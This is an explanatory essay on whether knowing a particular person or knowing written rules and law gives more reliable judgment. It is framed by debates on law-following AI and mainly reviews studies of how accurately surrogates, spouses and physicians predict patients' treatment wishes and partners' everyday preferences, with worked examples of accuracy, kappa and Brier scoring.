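# Knowing a Person or Following Written Rules: Which Gives More Reliable Judgment?

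## What is being compared, and how accuracy is scored

Before acting, a person can consider whether someone they know well would object, or whether a written rule they know well forbids the act. Developers of AI systems face a similar choice when they decide whether a system should be faithful to the wishes of the person it works for, the law, or a written set of principles. The answer depends partly on which of these anyone can interpret reliably.

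The AI researcher Rohin Shah finds it easier to tell when he is acting against the wishes of a person he knows than when he is breaking the law. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe thinks law is more definite than it looks, and probably more definite than human values.

Both statements could be true, because Shah compares the law with one known individual, while O'Keefe compares it with values in general. O'Keefe's later work keeps to the same comparison. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents, meaning systems that can do at a computer what a human expert can do, should refuse illegal actions even when their users ask for them. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list the advantages of law over morality as a guide: legal prohibitions are usually clearer, they come from a short list of recognised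 sources such as constitutions and statutes, and courts can settle disputes about them. It is less clear that law has these advantages over knowing a particular person, such as your sister, because you can ask her to settle a dispute about her wishes.

Shah's remark is also about ease, and he was describing only himself. A judgment can feel easy and still be wrong, so testing the remark against evidence requires measuring how often people are right about each kind of thing and whether they can tell when they are likely to be wrong.

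### Familiarity, rules and standards

Personal familiarity means knowledge of a particular individual gained by dealing with them over time. It excludes whatever a stranger could guess from the individual's age, country or religion, and this exclusion matters a good deal in scoring. A codified rule is a requirement written down in advance and applied to many cases. Examples include statutes and the specifications that AI companies publish to describe how their models should behave.

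Lawyers use the word "rule" more narrowly, as the opposite of a "standard". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, while a standard's is set afterwards, when a judge or jury looks at what happened. "55 miles per hour" is a rule and "reasonable speed" is a standard. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes a rule as a fixed legal result that follows from one or more triggering facts. A driver can use a speedometer to obey a speed limit of 65, but has to predict what someone else will consider reasonable to obey "reasonable speed".

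Montana once had a speed law with no numerical limit. It told motorists to drive no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, the brakes, the width of the road and other conditions. In March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour on a dry, almost empty road, and ticketed him. Two juries convicted him. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court asked the state's Attorney General what speed would have been lawful there, and he could not name one. Asked about a new car on a clear day in light traffic, he said it depended. "So I just don't know?" the court asked. "You don't know, but you have a lot of good guidance," he replied. About 190 officers were enforcing the law, each by individual judgment. The court struck down the speed provision as too vague for a criminal law.

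The legislature has since added numerical limits but kept the standard. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) sets a limit of 80 mph on rural interstates and 70 mph by day on most other highways, but also requires drivers to go slower whenever conditions make a lower speed "reasonable and prudent". A driver doing 60 mph in a blizzard may therefore be breaking the law despite being under the limit. How predictable "the law" is depends on whether we look at the numerical limits or the standard.

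Written principles for AI lean heavily toward standards. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) examine Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. Some of those principles ask for the response that is "most acceptable" or "less risky for humanity in the long run". He and colleagues point out that a model told to minimise harm might count only physical injury, or might also count hurt feelings and lost reputation, and might switch between these readings unpredictably. Courts deal with such wording in statutes through precedent, appeals and records of what the drafters intended, but He and colleagues find little that is comparable in current AI training. So although a published specification and a statute are both codified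 rules, readers have far more help in interpreting the statute.

People's wishes vary in the same way. A friend's request to leave your shoes at the door is a rule, while his request to be nice to his mother is a standard.

### Three different tasks

"Knowing what someone would object to" and "knowing what the law forbids" can each refer to different tasks. The comparison has to distinguish predicting a person's answer to a hard question, predicting a court's ruling, and noticing that an ordinary act would be objectionable or illegal. Shah's claim is about noticing, but researchers have mostly measured prediction.

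Most of the evidence on predicting a person's answer comes from medicine, where a surrogate (the person who decides on treatment for a patient who cannot decide) is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes how researchers test this. They ask a patient what should be done in an imagined situation, and separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left you in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake. Should the doctor try to revive you if your heart stops? More than 90 percent of the 151 scenarios, which came from 16 studies, concerned an intervention needed to save or sustain life. Many patients may have no settled view on such questions.

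As Shalowitz and colleagues note, researchers cannot find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, so they compare the surrogate's prediction with what the patient chose while well enough to answer. Later work uses much the same design. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found 26 studies of how well surrogates know patients' preferences. In all but one, researchers elicited those preferences with written cases or a structured questionnaire.

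Forecasts of court rulings are easier to score, because the court publishes its decision and the forecast is either right or wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a law-following AI agent might judge whether an act is legal by predicting what a court would do about it. That makes sense when the act's legality is in doubt. But no court will ever rule on most of what people do in a day, and people don't need a forecast to know that acts such as shoplifting are illegal.

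Noticing that an act raises a question is harder to study than either kind of prediction. In the treatment studies and the court forecasts, somebody has already posed the question, but a person about to forward a colleague's private email, or to burn garden waste on a dry afternoon, has to think of it before they can answer it. Nobody keeps a record of the acts that people consider and drop. A test would need a sample of ordinary acts and a trustworthy verdict on each, from the person concerned or from the law.

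A score on one task also doesn't establish how well someone would do on another. A husband may have no idea whether his wife would want resuscitation after three months in a coma, yet know that she would object to his selling her car. A lawyer who cannot predict how a supreme court will rule in a case that divides the justices may still give sound advice on parking, leases and tax. People who do poorly on hard questions may still be excellent at noticing problems, whether they rely on knowing a person or on knowing the law.

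### Scoring yes-or-no predictions

Researchers also score their results in different ways. The studies that Clayton and colleagues collected use percentages of agreement, kappa coefficients, correlations and regression models, and the choice of method can completely change the apparent result.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that match the true answer, with no correction for lucky guesses. It is a weak measure when most people give the same answer. A forecaster who knows the base rates, meaning how common each answer is in the whole group, can then score well without knowing any of the individuals, by predicting the majority's answer for everyone. This is called the majority guess.

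Suppose 80 percent of patients would refuse a treatment, their surrogates predict refusal 80 percent of the time, and surrogate and patient agree in 74 percent of pairs. A stranger who predicted refusal for every patient would be right 80 percent of the time, more often than the surrogates.

How much of the 74 percent is luck? If the surrogates had handed in their predictions at random, keeping the same proportions, both sides would say "refuse" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of pairs and both would say "accept" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 68 percent. Kappa measures how far the surrogates got from that level toward perfect agreement:

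kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement, so the surrogates' 0.19 is low. The stranger, who guesses the majority answer for every patient, has a kappa of exactly 0, because giving the same answer for everyone matches the patients' answers only as often as chance would. The surrogates therefore score higher than the stranger on kappa, even though the stranger is more accurate on the same data.

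Out of 100 pairs of patient and surrogate, 67 agree on refusal and 7 agree on acceptance. In another 13 the surrogate wrongly predicts acceptance, and in the remaining 13 the surrogate wrongly predicts refusal. The surrogates identified 7 of the 20 patients who wanted the treatment, and the stranger identified none. So the surrogates do know something about what the patients want. When a surrogate predicts acceptance, the chance that the patient would accept rises from 20 percent to 35 percent. That is still below 50 percent, so someone who cared only about accuracy would overrule every such prediction.

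Real data can look very much like this. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none there for a stroke, and the companion each patient had named as surrogate. They asked each patient and surrogate separately about four hypothetical strokes and counted how often the two made the same choice. The majority-guess column below is calculated from their counts.

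| Choice | Agreement | Majority guess | Kappa | AC1 | Surrogates' mean certainty (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 0.96 | 8.4 |
| Drug or a clot-removal procedure | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 | 0.87 | 8.0 |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 | 0.63 | 7.8 |
| Drug or a trial that shifts patients toward the better arm | 49% | 58% | −0.02 | −0.01 | 7.5 |

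The majority guess is the most accurate in every row. It has an unfair advantage here, because it comes from the same patients' answers, which a real stranger would not have seen. But Shalowitz and colleagues ran a fairer test, using a simple guessing rule built from earlier research on what Americans in general want. The rule matched patients' choices 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates in the same scenarios.

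In the top row, surrogates agreed with patients 96 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.18. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the agreement expected by chance is so high that there is little room to exceed it. Only 5 of the 200 patients refused the drug, and the surrogates correctly predicted one of those refusals. If they had predicted two, kappa would have been about 0.35. Bryant and colleagues conclude that kappa does not adequately reflect how well their pairs agreed, and they prefer Gwet's AC1, which uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement when answers are lopsided.

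AC1 is a reasonable measure of whether two sets of answers match, but a poor measure of what familiarity adds. In the 80/74 example, the surrogates would get an AC1 of about 0.62, while the stranger who writes "refuse" on every form would get about 0.76. To show whether knowing a person helps, the most informative report gives accuracy and the majority guess side by side, with kappa as a check and attention to how few people gave the rarer answer.

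The base-rate problem is much worse for noticing, because most ordinary acts offend nobody and break no law. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 acts are illegal. A person who never notices anything is right about 990 of them, an accuracy of 99 percent. A person who catches 8 of the 10 but raises 20 false alarms scores only 97.8 percent. A useful test of noticing therefore has to count misses and false alarms separately.

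### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters of court cases often give a probability rather than a yes or no, and a market price can serve as one. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the rulings they give a 70 percent chance will happen. Calibration bears on Shah's remark more directly than accuracy does, because finding a judgment easy is a kind of confidence, and calibration measures whether that confidence is justified. Someone who can tell when they are unsure can ask their spouse or a lawyer.

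The surrogates in the Michigan study rated how certain they were that their choices matched the patient's. Their certainty fell along with their accuracy from the first row of the table to the last, which Bryant and colleagues take as a sign of some calibration. But average certainty fell only from 8.4 to 7.5 out of 10, while agreement fell from 96 percent to 49 percent, about the rate expected from a coin flip. A rating out of ten is not a probability, so the exact gap is only a rough guide. Still, the surrogates seem to have recognized which questions were harder, but not how much harder they were.

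Calibration can also be misleading. In the 80/74 example, a stranger who knows nothing about any individual patient would be perfectly calibrated by saying "80 percent likely to refuse" about every one. The Brier score mostly corrects this problem. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

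The stranger who says 80 percent every time scores 0.04 on each patient who refuses and 0.64 on each who accepts, which averages to 0.16. Surrogates who state their predictions as certainties score 0.26, because they are wrong 26 times in a hundred and each error scores 1. Patients refuse about 84 percent of the time when their surrogate predicts refusal, and still refuse 65 percent of the time when the surrogate predicts acceptance. A forecaster who hedged by giving those two figures as the chances of refusal would score about 0.154. On this measure, even the best use of the surrogates' acquaintance with the patients improves on the stranger's score by less than 0.01.

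Scores for people and scores for law are hard to compare for two other reasons. Researchers study atypical cases, since courts and treatment studies both deal mostly with doubtful questions. The thing being predicted may also change. Patients revise their wishes, and the Montana Code Annotated lists sixteen amendments to the state's speed law between 1967 and 2023.

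## How well relatives predict a patient's treatment choices

When a patient can no longer decide about treatment, doctors ask a surrogate to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have. A daughter who would want every possible treatment for herself should refuse it for her father if he would have refused it. Patients can name a surrogate in advance, and if they haven't, the law often designates one. In Switzerland, Hungary and many US states, the role goes first to the spouse, then to adult children, then parents, then adult siblings, according to *Surrogate Decision Making* (Frey, Hertwig and Herzog, 2014).

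All this assumes that relatives know what the patient would want. Frey and colleagues tested that assumption with 64 Swiss families. One randomly chosen member of each family played the patient. In a separate room, she imagined eight states of ill health, each with three possible complications, and answered whether she would want treatment. One question described an accident that had left her in a persistent vegetative state and continued: "in this state you developed pneumonia, would you want to be treated with antibiotics?" Her relatives predicted her answers to all 24 questions, first individually and then as a group.

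### Overall accuracy

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: a systematic review* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Across 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 63 to 72). Their accuracy was highest, at 79 percent, for questions about treatment in the patient's current health and lowest, at 58 percent, for questions about dementia and stroke, where random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

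Some of that spread probably comes from how much patients agree with one another. Frey and colleagues grouped their scenarios by what the patients had chosen. Relatives were right about 85 percent of the time where more than two-thirds of patients wanted treatment, as with kidney failure, 70 percent where more than two-thirds refused it, and 60 percent where patients had no clear majority preference. So relatives were most accurate where most patients wanted treatment, which a stranger could also have predicted well, and least accurate where only knowledge of the individual would help.

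The score also depends on how researchers count "unsure" answers. In *Physicians Predictions of Elderly Outpatients' Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Druley, Ditto and colleagues (1993) let patients answer on a five-point scale from "definitely want" to "definitely do not want". They counted "unsure" as wanting treatment, as earlier researchers had, because the recommended practice in cases of doubt is to treat. An unsure patient and a predictor who says "definitely want" are therefore counted as agreeing.

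Measured accuracy also depends on how a study counts surrogates who are unsure. Clayton and colleagues' review of dementia studies lists two reports led by Moorman, each on 2,750 couples. In the earlier report, spouses were wrong 12 to 22 percent of the time and uncertain 11 to 16 percent of the time, depending on the scenario, which leaves 62 to 77 percent right. In the later report, they were right 74 percent of the time for a scenario involving pain and 87 percent for one involving cognitive impairment. The figures would match if the later report left out the uncertain spouses, since 62/(62 + 22) is 74 percent and 77/(77 + 12) is 87 percent. Leaving out "I don't know" answers can therefore raise measured accuracy by ten points or more, even when the spouses' answers are the same.

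The pooled 68 percent includes lucky guesses. Correcting for them with kappa requires knowing how many patients chose treatment in each scenario and how many surrogates predicted they would. The published studies didn't consistently give those counts, so Shalowitz and colleagues could report only uncorrected agreement.

Later research has found roughly similar accuracy. In the studies through 2022 that Clayton and colleagues collected, median accuracy was 71 percent, and about half the studies fell between 64 and 75 percent. They found no one who had worked out whether 71 percent is high or low, which depends on how accurately someone could predict without knowing the patient and on the best accuracy anyone could achieve.

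### Swiss couples and the majority guess

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Swiss couples, analysing answers from 667 people aged 50 and over whose partners had completed the same questionnaire. The questionnaire covered three medical treatments and eleven broader matters, such as dying without pain or not being a burden. Depending on the question, 35 to 81 percent predicted their partner's answer correctly. More than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather well" or "very well".

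The 81 percent was for a question about forgoing all life-prolonging measures after an accident, stroke or heart attack, when doctors think the patient is unlikely to regain the capacity to decide. In the sample, 94.6 percent would forgo them, so a stranger who answered "forgo" for everyone would have been right more often than the partners were.

The table compares the partners' errors with those of a stranger who always guesses the majority's answer. The stranger's column is calculated from the distribution of answers that Meier and colleagues report.

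| Treatment question | Majority answer | Stranger wrong | Partner wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-prolonging measures, recovery unlikely | Forgo (94.6%) | 5.4% | 8.4% |
| Resuscitation in current health | Want (63.3%) | 36.7% | 27.3% |
| Reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | Accept (59.1%) | 40.9% | 30.4% |

Partners got an average of 1.9 of the three questions right, while the stranger would have got about 2.2 (0.946 + 0.633 + 0.591). Partners seem to beat the stranger in the lower two rows, but they could tick "I have no idea", which the table doesn't count as an error.

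Partners got 81 percent right on the first question, so their average of 1.9 correct answers implies about 54 percent right on each of the other two. About 17 percent ticked "no idea" on those two, so of the partners who answered, about 65 percent were right, against 61 percent for the stranger. Partners may therefore know a little that a stranger doesn't on questions that divide people, but the comparison favors partners because those who knew least could decline to answer.

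The eleven broader questions used a four-point scale from "very important" to "not important". On average, partners picked the exact answer for 5.1 of the eleven and the correct half of the scale for 8.6. More than 90 percent of people rated being able to communicate, and being able to feed themselves, as important or very important. Partners chose the wrong half of the scale for these two questions 11 and 15 percent of the time. Answering "important" for everyone would have been wrong less than 10 percent of the time. Partners did worst at predicting how much the other person cared about choosing where to die, with 42 percent picking the wrong half.

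People could tell, to some extent, how well they knew their partner's treatment wishes. Those who said they knew them very well averaged about half a correct answer more, out of three questions, than those who said they knew them poorly or not at all. Some of that difference may be because less confident people ticked "no idea" more often, which earned no points. Among people who believed they knew their partner's wishes, 42 percent were wrong on the question about choosing where to die, the same as in the whole sample.

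Meier and colleagues warn that some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, which would make partners look more accurate than they are. Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness of Partner Preferences for End-of-Life Aspects and Treatments*, got similar results in an earlier analysis of 573 Swiss adults, where partners were right 44 percent of the time on the broader matters and 62 percent on the treatments.

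### Whether closer acquaintance helps

If personal familiarity makes these predictions accurate, people who know the patient better should predict better, and the comparison between relatives and doctors fits this. *Substituted judgment* (Seckler, Meier and colleagues, 1991), for instance, compared what chronically ill older patients decided about resuscitation with the views of a close relative and the patient's regular doctor. In the four studies in the 2006 review that tested both groups, relatives predicted better than doctors.

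Among relatives, an advantage for those who are closer is much harder to find. In the pooled studies, surrogates patients had chosen were right 69 percent of the time, and surrogates the law would assign were right 68 percent of the time. Frey and colleagues found 68 percent for chosen surrogates and 70 percent for legal ones. The two were the same person in 41 percent of families. A family member picked at random would have been right 67 percent of the time. Perhaps patients choose the relative they trust most, without much regard to who could predict their answers, or perhaps relatives hardly differ in how well they predict them.

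There is some evidence that spouses predict better than adult children. Clayton and colleagues describe a study of 202 pairs in which spouses' errors leaned less to one side than children's did, although their individual predictions missed by nearly as much. Spouses' predictions differed from the patients' answers by an average of 0.10 points, against 0.56 for adult children. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, and the spread of the errors was nearly the same in the two groups, with standard deviations of 0.94 and 1.0. In another study in the same review, wives were right 74 percent of the time and husbands 69 percent. The Swiss women, however, did no better than the Swiss men.

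Druley and colleagues tested directly whether doctors predict a patient's choices better when they have known the patient longer. Seventeen physicians at a family practice in Akron, Ohio, predicted whether 57 of their older patients would want resuscitation or artificial feeding in a coma or in advanced dementia. They had known these patients for an average of two and a half years and about 13 visits. Doctors who had known a patient longer did not predict better, although with so few patients the study could have missed a modest benefit.

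The physicians were right 61 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the question. Always predicting refusal would have been right 74 to 82 percent of the time, and kappa for the physicians never rose above 0.12. Each physician made a prediction, then interviewed the patient and learned the real answer before going on to the next patient. Average accuracy rose from 45 percent for the first patient to 80 percent by the third. The main change was that the physicians predicted refusal of artificial feeding more often. They had probably learned how older patients in general answer these questions, which would help them just as much with a patient they had never met.

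*On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) found that people who had been with their partner longer were more likely to decide in line with what they thought the partner wanted. That makes them more faithful surrogates, but their decisions are still only as accurate as their predictions. The quality of a relationship may improve those predictions more than its length does. Clayton and colleagues cite studies in which surrogates predicted better if they came from families with little conflict or felt secure in close relationships. The evidence is mixed on whether discussing treatment beforehand improves predictions.

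In the Swiss families, group discussion predicted the patient's choice correctly 71 percent of the time and a majority vote 72 percent, neither reliably better than a single relative. Voting improves accuracy when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes cancel out. But if most relatives share the same wrong idea of the patient, they will outvote one who knows better.

On the eight scenarios that divided patients most evenly, however, only the group methods did clearly better than chance at telling patients who wanted treatment from those who didn't. The overall score for voting also depends on how ties were counted. Seventeen percent of the votes were ties, and Frey and colleagues counted them as predictions of refusal because they expected relatives to overestimate how many patients want treatment. Had they counted ties as predictions of treatment, accuracy would have fallen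 to 64 percent.

### Projection and the direction of errors

Closeness makes little difference to how well relatives predict, and they often seem to base their predictions on their own wishes. *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues, 2001) compared surrogates' predictions with what the patients wanted and with what the surrogates wanted for themselves. The predictions were closer to the surrogates' own preferences than to the patients'. Psychologists call it projection when people use their own preferences to predict someone else's.

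Marks and Arkes (2008) examined whether the surrogates of seriously ill patients projected their own preferences onto the patients. Of the surrogates who got a prediction wrong, 62.5 percent in one comparison and 88.4 percent in another had substituted their own preference. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, about half of all wrong predictions would match the surrogate's own preference by chance. Chance could therefore account for much of the lower figure, but it is difficult to explain the higher one that way.

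Projection works well when nearly everyone wants the same thing, because your own answer is then likely to match your partner's. If 94.6 percent of people would forgo life-prolonging measures, two people picked at random would agree about 90 percent of the time (0.946² + 0.054²). Among the Swiss partners who gave a definite answer to that question, 91 percent were right. They may have known their partners' wishes, but they would have scored about the same by giving their own answers. Projection fails for patients whose wishes are unusual or differ from their relatives' wishes, and these patients most need a surrogate who knows them.

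In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) found that participants believed these decisions should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some apparent prediction errors may therefore come from surrogates who have a fair idea of what the patient wants but whose own willingness to take risks differs from the patient's.

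In the families Frey and colleagues studied, relatives' errors leaned toward too much treatment. The researchers measured how well relatives could tell which patients wanted treatment separately from which answer they tended to give when in doubt, because a simple score mixes the two. Overall, relatives could tell patients apart better than chance, but when in doubt they tended to predict that the patient would want treatment. Voting was the exception to this tendency, partly because of the rule for ties.

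Other groups have erred differently. Clayton and colleagues cite a study of families that had done little advance planning, in which White surrogates tended to predict too much treatment and Black surrogates too little. The physicians in Akron wrongly predicted refusal about as often as they wrongly predicted treatment, but because fewer patients wanted treatment, those patients were much more likely to be misjudged. On the four questions, the physicians wrongly predicted refusal for 53 to 80 percent of the patients who wanted treatment, and wrongly predicted treatment for 13 to 33 percent of those who refused. A surrogate who can't tell patients apart will mostly fail those who make the less common choice, whether that is treatment or refusal.

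### How consistent patients are themselves

Even a surrogate who knew exactly what a patient had wanted in the past would sometimes predict wrongly, because patients change their answers. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, compared what just over 600 older Americans said in 2012 and again in 2018 about life-prolonging treatment at the end of life. For a scenario with severe pain, 76 percent gave the same answer both times, and for one with severe disability, 86 percent did.

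Nationally, about 27 percent of people in both years would have accepted treatment in the pain scenario and about 16 percent in the disability scenario. Predicting refusal for everyone, without knowing anything about them, would therefore have been right about 73 and 84 percent of the time. Predictions based on what each person had said six years earlier were only two or three percentage points more accurate.

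These figures also allow a rough estimate of the best score any predictor could reach. Suppose that everyone has a settled preference but sometimes gives the other answer, because of a bad day or a different reading of the question. If the chance of this is *e* each time, two answers from the same person match when both reflect the settled preference or both depart from it:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

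For the pain scenario, agreement of 0.76 gives an *e* of about 0.14, so a predictor who knew everyone's settled preference would be right 86 percent of the time. For the disability scenario, the same calculation gives 92 percent.

A more pessimistic assumption is that some people always give the same answer while others have no preference and answer at random. To produce 76 percent agreement, 48 percent of people would have to be answering at random. Nobody can predict a random answer more than half the time, so the best possible score falls to 52 + 24 = 76 percent. For disability it falls to 86 percent. Mixtures of the two assumptions give results in between, so the best possible score is 76 to 86 percent for pain and 86 to 92 percent for disability. On the pain question, knowing the individual could therefore improve on the majority guess by at most 3 to 13 points.

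Both calculations treat every changed answer as noise. Over six years many people will really have changed their minds, and a spouse who kept up with them could exceed these ceilings. A retest after a few days would be a better guide. Carpenter, Kissel and Lee (2007), in *Preferences and Life Evaluations of Older Adults With and Without Dementia*, retested people after a week. They described both the consistency of people's answers and the accuracy of spouses' predictions as moderate to good. Both were lower for people with dementia.

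Studies of how often patients change their minds seem to conflict, largely because they measure different things. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same in 17 of 24 studies. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86 percent of 85 older people in Granada, Spain, kept their preferences over 18 months. But Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, found that at least half the patients changed their minds in 10 of 25 studies. They counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and some studies questioned patients as many as seven times. Each extra round of questions added about 7 percentage points to the share who had changed, so these figures don't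 set an upper limit on how accurately anyone can predict a single answer.

People who refuse treatment are more likely to keep that preference than people who want it. In the American survey, 86 percent of those who had refused treatment in the pain scenario still refused it six years later, as did 92 percent in the disability scenario. If the people interviewed twice were typical of the country, only about half of those who had wanted treatment could still have wanted it. But refusals can also change. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a summary of work by Lockhart, Ditto and colleagues, reports that between a quarter and a third of the people who had rated a condition such as coma as worse than death later rated it as better than death.

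Relatives who are right 68 or 71 percent of the time look better against a ceiling of this kind than against a perfect score. The remaining gap is probably closer to 10 or 20 points than to 30, but it is uncertain because the scenarios differ from study to study.

### What the scenarios leave out

All these scores come from people imagining illnesses they mostly don't have. The "patients" in the Swiss families were 41 years old on average, and the youngest was 15. If they only came up with their answers about pneumonia in a vegetative state when asked, their relatives could not have known those answers beforehand.

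The setting is artificial for surrogates too. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares this research to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guessed each other's answers. The paper criticizes researchers for being so preoccupied with whether surrogates "get it right" that they have neglected how surrogates actually decide. A real surrogate can see the patient, question the doctors and wait a few days to see whether a treatment helps. A questionnaire allows none of this, so real decisions could be better or worse than the scores suggest.

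Yes-or-no scoring also doesn't capture how strongly people feel. In Akron, 40 of the 57 patients said they definitely would not want resuscitation if they were in a coma. Physicians predicted "definitely not" for only 11 of the 57 and "probably not" for 36. The physicians may just have been cautious. But anyone trying to respect a person's wishes needs to know what that person would mind most, and a score that treats "probably not" and "definitely not" as the same answer can't measure this.

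Choices about prolonging life may be unusually hard to predict, because people are less settled about them than about other parts of their care. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked frail older people three times over 24 weeks how important six goals were to them. Only 61 percent gave a stable rating to extending life, compared with at least 80 percent for each of the other five goals, which included comfort, independence and staying out of hospital.

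A few of the studies Clayton and colleagues collected concern less drastic matters. In Hong Kong, caregivers predicted whether an older relative would want residential care. They were right 79.5 percent of the time when the relative had no cognitive impairment and 62.5 percent when the relative was impaired. In another study, 267 caregivers rated how much 24 aspects of daily life and care mattered to a relative with cognitive impairment. They were generally right about which aspects were important, but they underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24.

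## How well partners and friends predict everyday choices

Surrogates correctly predict a patient's wishes only 68 percent of the time. This may be because the questions are remote from daily life, such as what should happen after three months in a coma, which few couples have discussed. If so, partners should do much better at predicting each other's taste in food or films, which comes up far more often.

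In *Older but not wiser*, Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010) tested how well partners predict each other's preferences in 38 young couples, together for about two years on average, and 20 older couples, together for about 41. Everyone rated 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchen designs on a four-point scale from "don't like it at all" to "like it very much", then predicted their partner's ratings. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Partners were right 40.2 percent of the time, and the majority guess for each item would have been right 39.9 percent. Six to eight weeks later, 100 of the 116 participants rated everything again.

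| Share of ratings matching the partner's | Younger couples | Older couples |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's prediction | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| Majority guess for the age group | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| Predictor's own rating | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| How often predictors thought they were right | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| The person's own rating, weeks later | 55.0% | 49.9% |

The younger couples beat the majority guess by less than two points, and the older couples fell almost eight points short of it. The majority guess has the same unfair advantage here as in the Michigan stroke study, but people married for four decades should still predict a spouse's choices better than this.

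The scores look low partly because the scoring is strict. Predicting "somewhat like it" for someone who likes it very much counts as wrong. These tastes are also unsettled, as the bottom row shows. If partners used each of the four ratings as often as the people they were predicting for, their kappa would be about 0.19. On the same assumption, the kappa for people's agreement with their own earlier ratings would be only about 0.37.

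The researchers chose unfamiliar items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that nobody could answer from memory. This made the task harder than most predictions couples make at home, but it's a good test of whether people can extend what they know about someone to a new case. Couples did best with food (46 percent), which comes up every day, and worst with kitchens (33 percent).

A much larger experiment, reported by Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter (2018) in *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples*, used ordinary foods such as honey, peanuts and licorice. It included 1,427 couples from a representative German household panel, who had been together for 29 years on average. Predictions of a partner's ratings were off by an average of 1.06 points on a seven-point scale. Couples who had been together longer did slightly better, but another 30 years together was associated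 with an error only 0.15 points smaller. This contradicts the earlier result, and the newer finding deserves more weight because its sample was larger and more representative.

Older studies of products and attitudes report correlations between predictions and true answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. *An Anchoring and Adjustment Model of Spousal Predictions* (Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale, 1986) reports a correlation of only 0.27 between spouses' predictions of each other's preferences for new product concepts and their actual preferences. *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (Hoch, 1987) covers attitudes, interests and purchases. People's predictions correlated 0.51 with their spouse's answers and 0.08 with those of the average American consumer.

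### When projection helps

Some of the gap between 0.51 and 0.08 may come from similarity between spouses rather than from personal familiarity. People tend to marry people like themselves, so a man who assumes his wife would answer as he does will often be right.

Hoch therefore treats projection as a reasonable use of evidence. Your own answer is evidence of another person's, and the more alike you are, the stronger that evidence is. Projection is a mistake only if you rely on it more than the similarity justifies or ignore better information.

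Suppose that Anna and Ben would give the same answer to 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If Ben predicts Anna's answers by giving his own, he gets 75 right. To do better, he has to depart from his own answers where she really does differ. Say he departs from them on 20 questions:

- If he picks the 20 at random, about 5 will be real differences. He gains 5 and loses 15, and ends up with 65.
- If 8 of the 20 are real differences, he ends up with 75 + 8 − 12 = 71.
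- If 10 of the 20 are real differences, he ends up with 75, exactly where he started.
- If 12 of the 20 are real differences, he ends up with 79.

So Ben can be twice as good as chance at spotting where Anna differs from him and still not improve his score by using that knowledge. If they agreed on only 50 questions, guessing at random where she differs wouldn't lower his score on average, and any knowledge of Anna would raise it. People who are very similar need to know each other very well to predict each other's answers better than they would by projection.

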